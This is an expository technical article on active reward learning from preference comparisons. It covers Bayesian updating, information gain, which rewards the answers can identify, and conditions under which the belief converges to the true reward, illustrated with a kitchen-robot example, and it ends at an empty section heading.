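# Convergence of Active Reward Learning to the True Reward Function

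## Active reward learning and what convergence means

Active reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the learner, works out what someone wants by choosing which questions to ask them. A reward function scores every possible behaviour, with higher scores for behaviour the person likes better. The learner starts with a set of reward functions it considers possible and assigns a probability to each. It asks a teacher (the person or system whose reward it is trying to learn) a question, revises the probabilities after the answer, and uses them to choose the next question. The main theoretical question is whether, given enough answers, the probabilities concentrate on the teacher's actual reward function.

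Researchers began learning reward functions because hand-written ones go wrong so easily. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) notes that even people who are expert at both machine learning and walking struggle to write an objective that rewards walking on two legs. Asking people for scores does not help much, because few could reliably rate a robot's grasp from 0 to 10, an example from Stanford ILIAD's *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018). Comparisons are easier, so in most of this literature a teacher sees two options and says which is better. The question put to the teacher is called a query.

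In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a system generate its own pairs of driving trajectories for people to compare. In a simulated driving task, the system reached the desired reward faster than learners that did not choose their questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models on human judgments, uses the same sort of comparison. The practical issue in RLHF is a limited annotation budget, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes active learning as deciding which comparisons to request and from which annotators.

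### The learning loop

Barnett and colleagues give the procedure in ten lines of pseudocode, which can serve as a template. The learner begins with a prior, its probability distribution over rewards before any answers. It produces a query and gets an answer from a teacher. It then multiplies the probability of each candidate reward by the probability that a teacher with that reward would have given that answer, and rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next round. Their learner takes its queries at random and chooses which of several teachers to ask, whereas most other learners have one teacher and choose the query. The query rule is the procedure that chooses the next query based on the learner's current distribution over rewards.

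To run the loop, the learner needs a way of writing down rewards. The usual choice is a weighted sum of features:

R = w·φ

Here φ is a list of numbers, called features, that describe an option, and w is a list of weights, one per feature. For a self-driving car, Stanford ILIAD suggests features such as speed, alignment with the lane and distance to the nearest car. Learning the reward then means learning w. This form still works when the learner has no useful features, because it can give each item its own feature, whose weight is that item's reward. The features could also be the internal outputs of a neural network.

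The learner also needs an answer model, an assumption about how likely each answer is under each candidate reward. Nearly everyone uses the logistic one. If x is the feature difference between the two options (first minus second), then

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·x))

Here w·x is the difference in reward between the options, and the rationality parameter β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better one. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random. As β grows without limit, the probability of a mistake goes to zero, though tied options remain equally likely to be chosen. For a reward difference of 1, the teacher picks the better option with probability 0.731 when β = 1 and 0.982 when β = 4. The teacher errs often when the options are nearly equal in value and rarely when they are far apart, which is roughly how people behave.

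Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model, and reward-learning papers often call a teacher who follows it Boltzmann-rational. In RLHF, a neural network usually replaces the weighted sum, but the logistic function stays, as in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025). β is omitted because the network can scale its rewards to the same effect. Where β does appear, authors commonly assume that the learner knows it. Barnett and colleagues make this assumption, as does *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), in which the teacher gives demonstrations instead of comparisons.

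### A running example with two candidates

Suppose a household robot can clear a kitchen in ways that differ in how much time they save and how much noise they make. The robot considers only two reward functions possible. Candidate A has weights (1, −1), so a unit of noise cancels a unit of time saved. Candidate B has weights (1, −2), so noise counts double. Each candidate has a prior probability of 0.5, and β = 1.

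The robot asks about two options with feature difference x = (2, 1): the first saves two more units of time and makes one more unit of noise. Under A the reward gap is 2 − 1 = 1, so a teacher with that reward prefers the first option with probability 0.731. Under B the gap is 2 − 2 = 0 and the teacher is indifferent, with probability 0.5. If the teacher picks the first option, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | first preferred) = (0.5 × 0.731) / (0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.594

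A single answer raises the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.594. If the teacher had picked the second option, the belief would have dropped to 0.350. The drop is larger than the rise because the second option is the less likely answer under A.

This update is simple arithmetic with two candidates, but with continuous weights the posterior has no simple shape, so learners work with samples from it. According to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the need to sample is why earlier Bayesian methods kept to rewards with few parameters, such as linear ones. Some learners also simplify the answer model. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) speeds up the sampling by replacing the logistic probability of the observed answer with the smaller of 1 and exp(w·x), with the sign of x reversed if the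 teacher picked the second option. In the kitchen example, an answer in favour of the first option then gets the value 1 under both A and B, so the belief stays at 0.5. Convergence theorems generally concern the exact update, so they do not automatically apply to an implementation like this.

### Entropy, KL divergence and information gain

Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. For a finite set of candidates with probabilities p(w),

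H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

With natural logarithms, the even prior over A and B has entropy 0.693, the maximum for two candidates, and certainty has entropy 0. For continuous weights, an integral replaces the sum, and the result depends on the weights' units, so its absolute size means little.

An answer can raise entropy. If the robot asks the same query twice and gets "first" and then "second", its belief in A falls from 0.594 to 0.440, and entropy rises from 0.675 to 0.686. But the entropy the learner expects after the next answer, averaged over the possible answers, cannot exceed its current entropy.

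Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two sets of answer probabilities on the supposition that one of them is true. If p holds the true probabilities of each answer y and q a rival's,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

This is the average difference, per answer, between the log-probability that the true reward assigns to the teacher's answer and the log-probability that the rival assigns to it. It is never negative, and it is zero only when both rewards assign the same probabilities to the answers. For the query (2, 1), each answer favours A over B by 0.111 on average if the teacher has reward A, and B over A by 0.120 if the teacher has reward B. The two figures differ because the teacher gives each answer with a different probability in each case.

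To calculate that margin the learner would have to know which reward is true. Information gain avoids the difficulty by averaging over the learner's own belief. It is the expected fall in entropy from one more answer:

information gain = H(now) − Σ P(y) H(after answer y)

*Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) credits the idea of expected information gain to Lindley in 1956. This quantity equals both the mutual information between the answer and the reward and the expected KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) lists these equivalences and describes the criterion as dominant in many fields.

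*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) expresses information gain as the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward. This form is the most useful for understanding which queries the rule favours. In the paper's example, a robot learning how fast to move asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The robot cannot predict the answer, but neither could anyone who knew the user's taste exactly, because the two speeds feel the same. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from noise in the user's answer, so the query gives almost no information about the reward.

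Three queries in the kitchen example, all put to the even prior, show how much the choice matters:

| Feature difference x | P(first) under A | P(first) under B | Belief in A after "first" | Belief in A after "second" | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.594 | 0.350 | 0.029 |
| (4, 3) | 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.860 | 0.234 | 0.208 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

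A learner that maximises information gain would ask (4, 3), where A and B favour opposite options, and would expect roughly seven times as much information as from (2, 1). The query (1, 0) varies only time saved, on which A and B agree, so no number of answers to it could tell them apart. Some pairs of rewards cannot be told apart by any available query. All these figures assume that the teacher's reward is one of the candidates. David MacKay suspected in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, an early treatment of such criteria, that this dependence on a correct hypothesis space might be their main weakness.

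### What "converges" can mean

Papers on reward learning use "convergence" for claims of very different strength, so readers can mistake a proof of one for a proof of another.

The weakest meaning of convergence is that the belief settles, so that further answers eventually stop moving it. Kujala (2015), in *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation*, proves that under a correct model, the posterior average of any quantity with a finite prior average tends to a limit with probability one, whatever queries the learner asks. The first update illustrates the reason. Before asking (2, 1), the learner gives probability 0.616 to "first" and 0.384 to "second". Its expected belief in A after the answer is 0.616 × 0.594 + 0.384 × 0.350, which equals its current belief of 0.5 up to rounding. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its present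 value is a martingale, and a bounded martingale must converge. The belief can still settle without identifying the true reward function, as it does for a learner that asks (1, 0) forever and stays at 0.5.

Posterior consistency, the claim that matters for learning the reward, holds when the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of the true reward tends to 1. With two candidates, this means that the probability of the true one tends to 1. With continuous weights, the definition needs neighbourhoods because any single point may have probability zero throughout. Kujala proves the strong version, convergence with probability one, for almost every true reward that the prior allows. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) has a version "in probability" for comparisons that a learner chooses as it goes, which is a somewhat weaker guarantee about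 any single run. For any fixed distance, the posterior probability of weights further than that from the truth is very likely to be small once the learner has enough answers.

A learner can check whether its belief has narrowed, but not whether it has narrowed to the true reward. Barnett and colleagues describe their loop as repeating until the belief reaches the correct reward, but their pseudocode stops when entropy falls below a threshold, which can also happen when the belief is concentrated on the wrong candidate. The risk is tolerable if the prior and the answer model are right, because a learner that stops when one candidate reaches a probability of 0.95 will then be wrong at most one time in twenty, averaged over the teachers that the prior describes. If either is wrong, that bound may not hold. Experimenters often avoid the problem by simulating the teacher. Stanford ILIAD, for instance,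 assumed a true reward in its simulations and measured how close the estimate came to it. Experimenters can't make this measurement with a human teacher, which is much of the reason for wanting a theorem.

The last claim is that the action the learner picks from its belief is the best one under the true reward. Bajgar and colleagues treat this as a separate objective from learning the reward, since a learner may identify the better action long before it can determine how much better it is. If the robot's only decision is between two options that differ by (3, 1), the first is better under both A and B, so the robot can act optimally even with a belief of 0.5. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) also notes that different rewards often lead to the same best behaviour.

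### Why choosing the queries makes the question harder

Standard consistency theorems assume that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A learner that picks its own queries violates this assumption, because each query depends on earlier answers. If the answer to (2, 1) decides whether (4, 3) or (1, 0) comes next, then chance in the first answer determines what evidence the second can supply. The update needs no correction, because the query rule uses only past answers, which the learner has already taken into account, and once the reward and the query are fixed, the next answer is a fresh draw from the answer model. The usual proof, however, relies on evidence against each wrong candidate building up at a steady average rate, and an unlucky run of early answers might steer the learner towards queries that would never expose its mistake. Kujala points out that most earlier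 theory dealt with independent, identically distributed data, and that the few exceptions usually treated the sequence of observations as fixed in advance, so neither applies when the sequence is random. The convergence theorem of Barnett and colleagues covers random queries, with only the teachers chosen actively, so it does not cover a learner that also selects the queries.

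## Which rewards the answers can tell apart

However a learner chooses its queries, it can't learn more about the reward than it would from unlimited answers to every available query. The teacher's reward affects the learner's belief only through the probabilities of the answers. If two candidate rewards give the same answer probabilities on every available query, each answer multiplies the learner's probabilities for both candidates by the same number, so the ratio between them never changes.

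Two rewards are distinguishable if at least one available query has different answer probabilities under them. Rewards that no available query can distinguish form an equivalence class, and a learner can at best identify the class that contains the true reward. Within that class, the relative probabilities of the rewards depend only on the prior.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out these classes for several kinds of answer. They count the ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward in the class leads to the same result. Suppose the kitchen robot can ask only (1, 0), which cannot separate A from B. If its later decisions also involve only time saved, it doesn't need to know which candidate is right. But if it has to choose between options that differ by (4, 3), A favours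 the first and B the second, and the robot can only rely on its prior.

### Constants and scale

Comparisons cannot reveal whether the same constant has been added to the reward of every option. The logistic formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so raising them from 3 and 2 to 103 and 102 leaves the answer probabilities unchanged. The usual remedy is a convention, such as setting the reward of one reference option to zero. A constant added to the reward of each step, however, can be detected by comparing options of different lengths, because an extra 1 per step adds 5 to a five-step option and 3 to a three-step one.

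The scale of the weights is ambiguous only when the learner does not know β. The weights and the rationality parameter enter the formula as the product βw, so a teacher with weights (2, −2) and β = 1 gives the same answer probabilities as one with weights (1, −1) and β = 2. The learner can still find the direction of w, meaning the relative sizes of the weights, which is enough to tell which of two options is better. But a learner that assumes β = 1 when the true value is 2 will settle on weights twice as large as the true ones, if its prior allows them. It will then predict the teacher's answer probabilities correctly, so more data of the same kind cannot reveal the mistake.

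The kitchen candidates avoid this problem because both give time saved a weight of 1. Suppose the robot does not know β and asks only about noise, with x = (0, 1). Candidate A with β = 2 and candidate B with β = 1 both give the noisier option a probability of 0.119. The query (1, 0) separates the two combinations, with probabilities of 0.881 and 0.731. This query could not distinguish A from B when β was known, but here its answers reveal β. Barnett and colleagues give the learner every teacher's β, which is more than it needs. If the teachers share a reward, one teacher's β would be enough in principle, because their answers to the same queries reveal the ratios between their β values.

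### The span test for linear rewards

Suppose the reward is linear and β is known, positive and finite. The logistic function always rises as the reward gap rises, so two weight vectors w and w′ give the same answer probability on a query x exactly when

(w − w′)·x = 0

The answers can tell all weight vectors apart if and only if the feature differences x of the available queries span the weight space. If they do, only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them, so w and w′ must be equal. If they don't, some nonzero vector v is at right angles to every x, and the learner cannot tell w from w + v or from w + 100v.

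With d weights, d linearly independent queries are enough to determine them. Suppose that over very many repetitions the teacher picks the first option 73.1% of the time on both (2, 1) and (4, 3). With β = 1, a probability p corresponds to a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1 in both cases. So 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 and 4w₁ + 3w₂ = 1, and the only solution is (1, −1), candidate A. The first query alone would leave a line of solutions, including (0.5, 0), which describes a teacher who doesn't mind noise.

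A learner with only a few candidate rewards needs less information to tell them apart. A and B differ by (0, 1), so any query in which noise varies will separate them. The query (1, 0) will not, because (0, 1)·(1, 0) = 0.

Queries fail the test most obviously when a feature never differs between the options. They also fail when features always vary together. If every unit of time saved adds exactly one unit of noise, each query is a multiple of (1, 1), and the learner can find w₁ + w₂ but neither weight separately. When each item has its own weight, the learner also needs comparisons that link all the items. If it compares soups only with soups and desserts only with desserts, it can learn the differences within each group but not how any soup compares with any dessert.

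*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) reaches the same condition for a teacher who demonstrates the best of several options. If some nonzero v has the same dot product with the features of every option, the learner may never recover the weights in the direction of v. The paper measures how far a set of options is from this failure by its spread, a singular value of the centred feature matrix. Its bound on the error in the weights is inversely proportional to the spread. Queries can therefore pass the span test and still be a poor basis for learning, for example in a kitchen where time saved and noise almost always rise together.

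The span also determines which later decisions are safe. If the feature difference of a new pair is a linear combination of differences the robot has already asked about, its reward gap is the same combination of the known gaps. For example, (6, 4) is the sum of (2, 1) and (4, 3), so under A its gap is 1 + 1 = 2. If the feature differences in all of a robot's decisions lie within the span of its queries, it doesn't need to learn the remaining weights.

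The convergence theorem of Barnett and colleagues holds only if the queries can distinguish the true weights from the others. The theorem doesn't state this condition, but their restaurant simulation meets it because it draws cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options independently.

### Why a teacher's errors reveal magnitudes

If the teacher always picks the better option, the answer to a query shows only the sign of w·x. Take the query (3, 1), for which the reward gap is 2 under A and 1 under B. An error-free teacher picks the first option in both cases, so the robot learns nothing about which candidate is right. A teacher with β = 1 picks the worse option 12% of the time under A and 27% under B, so the robot can infer the size of the gap from the error rate.

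A learner with an error-free teacher can recover some of this by choosing its queries well. The query (3, 2) has a gap of 1 under A and −1 under B, so one answer distinguishes A from B. If the options can vary freely, the signs of the gaps alone determine the direction of w, but not its scale.

The loss is greater when the learner has a fixed list of outcomes and no features that connect them, because error-free comparisons then give it only a ranking. Suppose one candidate assigns three outcomes the rewards 0, 3 and 4, and another assigns them 0, 1 and 4. Both rank the outcomes the same way, but they differ on whether a robot should take the middle outcome for certain or a coin flip between the best and the worst. The coin flip is worth 2 on average under both, so the robot should take the middle outcome if the first candidate is right and the coin flip if the second is. A teacher with β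 = 1 would reveal which is right, because it would prefer the middle outcome to the worst with probability 0.953 under the first candidate and 0.731 under the second.

Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study contain enough information to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment, but error-free comparisons sometimes do not. They give only a ranking, which is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. An error-free teacher who compared gambles would supply the missing information.

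All of this depends on the teacher erring more often when the two options have similar rewards. If a teacher errs 10% of the time on every query, however large the difference in reward, the answer to (3, 1) is "first" with probability 0.9 under both candidates, and the errors give no information about the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues point out that in many kinds of noise, unlike in the logistic model, the error rate does not depend on this difference.

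If errors are informative, a less reliable teacher may sometimes be the better one to ask. Barnett and colleagues examined this numerically. For normally distributed beliefs with various means and widths, they calculated which β would give the lowest expected error after one answer, using squared error and log loss. The expected log loss equals the expected entropy after the answer, so minimising it is the same as maximising information gain.

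When the belief was centred on zero, a higher β was better, because the learner did not yet know which option was worth more. A high β was also better when the belief was broad. When the belief was narrow and lay to one side of zero, a lower β was better, in some cases about 1, because the learner could already predict a reliable teacher's answer and only had to learn how much more one option was worth than the other.

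Both effects appear in the kitchen example, starting from the even prior:

| Query x | Reward gap under A | Reward gap under B | Information gain, β = 1 | Information gain, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 1 | −2 | 0.208 | 0.646 |
| (3, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.006 |

On (4, 3), the candidate rewards rank the options differently, and the more reliable teacher gives three times as much information as the less reliable one. On (3, 1), the rewards rank the options the same way and differ only in the margin between them, so the less reliable teacher gives more information. The information gain on (3, 1) peaks at about 0.024, when β is near 1.6.

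In the restaurant simulation, Barnett and colleagues used 21 teachers with β values spaced evenly from 0 to 4, and ran 100 queries in each of 100 trials. Choosing the teacher by either measure worked better than always asking the most reliable teacher, always asking the one with β = 1, or picking one at random. The best β fell as the learner's belief narrowed. These results are numerical, not proved, and they depend on the learner knowing each teacher's β. Without it, the learner could not tell a small reward gap from an unreliable teacher.

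### Rewards earned step by step

In a task that unfolds over time, the reward function scores each step, in which an action a takes the robot from a state s to a next state s′. The return of a sequence of steps is the sum of their rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ per step. This setting has an ambiguity of its own, called potential-based shaping. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, with zero for states where the task ends, and change the reward of every step to

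R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each step adds γΦ(s′) to the reward for the state s′ that the robot enters and subtracts Φ(s) for the state s that it leaves. The intermediate terms cancel in the discounted sum, so the return of an n-step sequence from s₀ to sₙ changes by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Over a whole trajectory, whether it ends or goes on forever, the first term vanishes and only −Φ(s₀) remains. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward is a special case. For example, with γ = 0.9, setting Φ to −10 in every state adds 1 to the reward at each step.

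Suppose Φ is 10 at the sink and 0 elsewhere, and the robot starts in the doorway. The shaping doesn't change the returns of whole trajectories from the doorway, so a teacher who compares them gives the same answers. But if two of these trajectories are cut off after two steps, one with the robot at the sink and the other with it at the table, then with γ = 0.9 the shaping adds 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 to the first fragment's return and nothing to the second's. Comparing fragments can therefore reveal the shaping.

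Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every step that can occur. They compare a one-step fragment with an empty one, whose return is 0, and calculate the step's reward from the answer probability. A human teacher might find it hard to say whether one step is better than none, and Skalse and colleagues note that the result depends on allowing such comparisons. If all fragments have the same length, a constant added to every step's reward cancels out again.

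A learner that compares whole trajectories still cannot detect shaping if Φ has the same value at every starting state. If it only compares trajectories from the same starting state, it also cannot detect differences in Φ between starting states, so it has a reason to include different starting states in the same query.

Demonstrations distinguish fewer rewards. Bajgar and colleagues use a logistic model, in which the demonstrator chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*), where Q* is the best expected return after that action. Shaping with any Φ lowers Q* by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so it doesn't change these probabilities. The demonstrator's choices also depend only on the average reward over the states that an action might lead to. If mopping is equally likely to leave the floor streaky or spotless, a reward of 0 for both outcomes produces the same demonstrations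 as −10 for streaky and 10 for spotless. Perfectly optimal demonstrations reveal even less, which Bajgar and colleagues give as one objection to methods that assume them.

The table summarises what unlimited data cannot determine about the reward when β is known, according to Skalse and colleagues. It leaves out the rewards of steps that can never occur, which remain undetermined in every case.

| What the teacher judges or shows | Teacher errs by the logistic rule | Teacher never errs |
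|---|---|---|
| Fragments of any length | Nothing | Scale; in some environments, everything but the ranking of steps and which of them have zero reward |
| Whole trajectories | Shaping with equal Φ at all starting states | The same shaping, scale, and in some environments more |
| Demonstrations | All shaping, and how reward is divided among an action's possible next states | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

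Shaping never changes which behaviour is best, so it is harmless if the aim is to find that behaviour. But the way reward is divided among next states matters once the environment changes. If a new mop leaves the floor spotless 90% of the time, the average reward for mopping stays at 0 under the first pair of rewards but rises to 8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's transition probabilities change, a reward function that fits the old demonstrations perfectly can give that action any average reward.

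A convergence theorem for demonstrations can therefore guarantee only that the belief concentrates on an equivalence class of rewards. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li et al., 2023) proves such a theorem for a learner that does not choose its demonstrations. The learner also has examples from other tasks with known rewards, which it uses to estimate how likely each demonstration is under each reward. Two rewards count as equivalent if they give demonstrations the same probabilities.

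The theorem assumes that the set of possible rewards is closed and bounded, and that the prior gives positive probability to rewards arbitrarily close to the truth in KL divergence. As the numbers of demonstrations and examples both grow, the posterior probability of rewards that predict nearly the right demonstrations tends to 1. The theorem gives no convergence rate. Because closeness depends only on the predicted demonstrations, a posterior concentrated on a wrong reward that predicts the right demonstrations would still satisfy the theorem's conclusion.

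Mandyam and colleagues also tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in one corner. The posterior mean put the highest reward in the correct corner but gave wrong values to some other squares. They count this estimate as a member of the true reward's class because an agent would still head for that corner, but their theorem uses a stricter standard. They attribute the errors to the difficulty of estimating 25 separate rewards, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ambiguity.

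### Changing the task

Many of these ambiguities arise because the learner sees the teacher in only one task. Amin and colleagues study a learner that watches the same teacher in many tasks. The teacher has a fixed reward for each state, which the learner does not know. For example, a driver may value courtesy both when parking and when overtaking. Each task adds its own known reward, and the teacher demonstrates the best behaviour for the sum of the two.

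A single task cannot identify the person's reward, but answers across all possible tasks determine it up to an added constant. The proof takes two rewards θ and θ′ that differ by more than a constant, and builds a task whose known reward is −θ′. If the person's reward is θ′, it cancels the known reward and all behaviour is equally good. If it is θ, the total reward is θ − θ′, which makes some states better than others, and with suitable transitions the person will avoid the worse ones.

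When the learner can choose the tasks, it can measure the reward by binary search. In each state it offers the person two actions, staying put or moving to a reference state with reward 0. Suppose the person's reward for staying is 0.3, and the learner knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. With no task reward the person stays, so their reward is at least 0. When the learner adds a task reward of −0.5 for staying, the person leaves, so their reward is at most 0.5. With −0.25 the person stays, so their reward is between 0.25 and 0.5. Seven tasks are enough to find it to within 0.01, and since one task can test every state at once, the number of tasks does not grow with the number of states. The learner recovers magnitudes even though the person never errs, because each demonstration compares the unknown reward with a known amount in the same units.

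Skalse and colleagues show that combining two different kinds of data leaves less ambiguity than using either alone if each rules out reward functions that the other allows. But in a fixed environment, most of the sources they examined have similar ambiguities, and they suggest that data from several environments would be more useful.

For the case where the learner has no control over the tasks, Amin and colleagues give an algorithm that makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, where d is the number of unknown reward parameters and a mistake is a loss of more than ε in a task. The bound does not imply that the learner identifies the reward. If the same task keeps coming up, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, while still knowing little about what the person would want in a different task.

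## Why the belief concentrates when queries keep separating the candidates

Even when some available query separates the true reward from each of its rivals, the learner still has to ask it, and usually many times, because a teacher who errs supplies only a little evidence with each answer. The easiest way to track that evidence is through the odds of A against B, meaning the probability of A divided by the probability of B. The rescaling in Bayes' rule cancels in this ratio, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication by each answer's likelihood into addition:

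log( Pₙ(A) / Pₙ(B) ) = log( P₀(A) / P₀(B) ) + Σ log( p(yᵢ | A, xᵢ) / p(yᵢ | B, xᵢ) )

Here P₀ is the prior, Pₙ is the posterior after n answers, and yᵢ is the answer to query xᵢ. Each answer adds a number to the log odds. If the teacher's reward is A, the expected value of that number is the query's KL divergence, which is never negative, so on average the log odds never fall. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and log odds of 0 are even odds, 3 is about 20 to 1, and 7 is about 1,100 to 1.

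For the kitchen robot, with an even prior, β = 1 and A as the true reward, the numbers are:

| Query x | "First" adds | "Second" adds | Average per answer | Expected log odds after 100 answers | Standard deviation after 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.814 | −0.186 | 0.083 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| (2, 1) | 0.380 | −0.620 | 0.111 | 11.1 | 4.4 |
| (4, 3) | 1.814 | −1.186 | 1.007 | 100.7 | 13.3 |

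Log odds of 8.3 mean odds of about 3,900 to 1 in favour of A, and log odds of 11.1 mean about 66,000 to 1. A single run can fall well short of the average. After 100 answers to (0, 1), there is still roughly a 3% chance that the robot assigns B a higher probability than A. But the expected total grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. For (2, 1), the expected total is 1.1 after ten answers, with a standard deviation of 1.4, and 111 after a thousand answers, with a standard deviation of 14. If the learner keeps repeating one query that separates A from B, the log odds go to infinity by the law of large numbers, so the probability of A tends to 1.

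### The evidence must add up to infinity

A learner that varies its queries gets a different KL divergence from each one. Its belief concentrates on the true reward only if, for every rival, these divergences sum to infinity over the queries it actually asks. Suppose the robot also considers a candidate C with weights (2, −1), and gives A, B and C equal prior probabilities. If it asks only (0, 1), it will rule out B but end with a belief of 0.5 in each of A and C, because they give identical answer probabilities on that query.

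The robot's belief can fail to concentrate even when every query separates the true reward from the rival. Suppose the robot's options become increasingly alike, so that its nth query is (0, 1/n). Every query still separates A from B. For small differences, however, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the difference, here about 1/(8n²), and those terms have a finite sum. The exact total over infinitely many answers is about 0.159 nats, slightly less than the robot would expect from two answers to (0, 1). Its belief in A would typically settle between 0.4 and 0.7.

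If the differences shrink more slowly, with (0, 1/√n) as the nth query, the divergences are about 1/(8n). Their sum is infinite, so the belief converges to A. But the sum grows like one eighth of the logarithm of n, so the robot would need more than 10²⁸ answers to reach the expected log odds of 8.3 that 100 answers to (0, 1) give. An infinite sum ensures convergence only in the limit, and a learner can meet this condition without learning anything useful in practice.

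### When the next query depends on earlier answers

An unlucky start can permanently mislead a learner that picks its own queries. For example, a robot might ask (2, 1) while its belief in A is at least 0.1, and switch to (1, 0) forever once the belief falls below that. If A is true, early answers push the belief below 0.1 in 6% to 11% of runs, and in those runs the robot never recovers. Averaging over all runs would hide these failures, so convergence requires the evidence to add up to infinity within each run.

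The proof splits the running total into the sum of the KL divergences of the queries the robot has asked and a remainder due to chance. Once the robot has chosen a query, the answer is still a fresh random draw, so the expected change in the remainder is zero. The remainder is therefore a martingale, whatever rule the robot uses to choose queries.

A version of the law of large numbers holds for martingales, whose terms need not be independent. It compares the luck with its accumulated variance, the sum of the variances of the individual answers' contributions. The luck settles at a finite value if the accumulated variance stays finite, and becomes negligible relative to that variance if it goes to infinity. In the logistic model with bounded reward gaps, the KL divergence of a query is at least a fixed fraction of the variance it adds. In the table above, the fraction is between 0.42 and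 0.57 for every query that separates A from B. So when the KL divergences sum to infinity, the luck becomes negligible relative to their sum, and the log odds go to infinity. When the sum is finite, so is the accumulated variance, and the log odds settle at a finite value, as they do for the robot whose options become too alike.

This argument assumes that the sum is infinite. It does not show that any particular query rule makes it infinite, and for rules that seek information, proving this requires a separate theorem.

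### The same condition in adaptive regression

Statisticians faced this problem earlier in linear regression, where each observation is y = w·x plus an error and the experimenter chooses each x based on earlier observations. The standard result, from Lai and Wei's *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models* (1982), concerns the matrix M = Σ xxᵀ. Its smallest and largest eigenvalues, λmin and λmax, measure how much the observations have varied in the least and most explored directions.

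In the theorem as restated in *A Note on an Estimation Problem in Models with Adaptive Learning* (Christopeit and Massmann, 2013), the least-squares estimate converges to the true weights with probability one if λmin goes to infinity and grows faster than log λmax. The errors must average zero given the past, and their size must be limited (slightly more than a finite variance is enough).

The first half of this condition is equivalent to the infinite-sum condition. For a unit vector v, vᵀMv is Σ (v·x)², and λmin is its smallest value over all directions. In the logistic model with bounded gaps, the KL divergence between w and w′ is roughly proportional to ((w − w′)·x)². So the divergences sum to infinity for every rival w′ exactly when λmin goes to infinity.

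The logarithm comes from a lemma that Chang and Lin (1995) restate in *Stochastic Regression Model with Heteroscedastic Disturbance*. The estimated weights can give a smaller sum of squared errors than the true weights, but the difference grows no faster than log λmax, even if each x depends on earlier errors. The squared distance between the estimated and true weights is at most this difference divided by λmin, so it goes to zero if λmin grows faster than log λmax.

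Suppose a robot that receives numerical ratings alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1/√k), where k counts the rounds. After k rounds λmax is k and λmin is about log k, so the condition just fails. Lai and Wei called their condition "in some sense the weakest possible" and gave an example in which a marginal violation makes the estimate inconsistent. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as an economic model studied by Christopeit and Massmann shows. In their model, people forecast using an estimate that gradually settles down, and since that estimate is also the regressor, the data vary less and less. The ratio of log λmax to λmin tends to a nonzero constant, yet the least-squares estimate still converges to the truth.

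How evenly the queries must cover the directions also depends on how the learner uses the answers. Yao and Zhang (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limit of the Stochastic Gradient Identification Algorithm*, study an estimator that takes one gradient step per observation and never reuses old data. Least squares converges even when the ratio of λmax to λmin grows almost as fast as the total squared size of the regressors. The gradient method is only known to converge when the ratio grows more slowly than the logarithm of that total, and there are counterexamples when it grows like that logarithm raised to any power above one. Yao and Zhang's proof also depends on an infinite sum, because an error that shrinks by successive factors 1 − a₁, 1 − a₂ and so on goes to zero exactly when the a's sum to infinity.

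These results are about numerical observations, but a comparison gives only a choice, whose probability is a nonlinear function of the weights. *Asymptotic Properties of Nonlinear Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models* (Lai, 1994) proves consistency in a setting closer to this one, where each observation is a function of the unknown parameters plus an error, and the function may depend on earlier observations. A logistic teacher fits this form if the answer is coded as 0 or 1 and the error is the answer minus the probability that it is 1.

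### The convergence theorem of Barnett and colleagues

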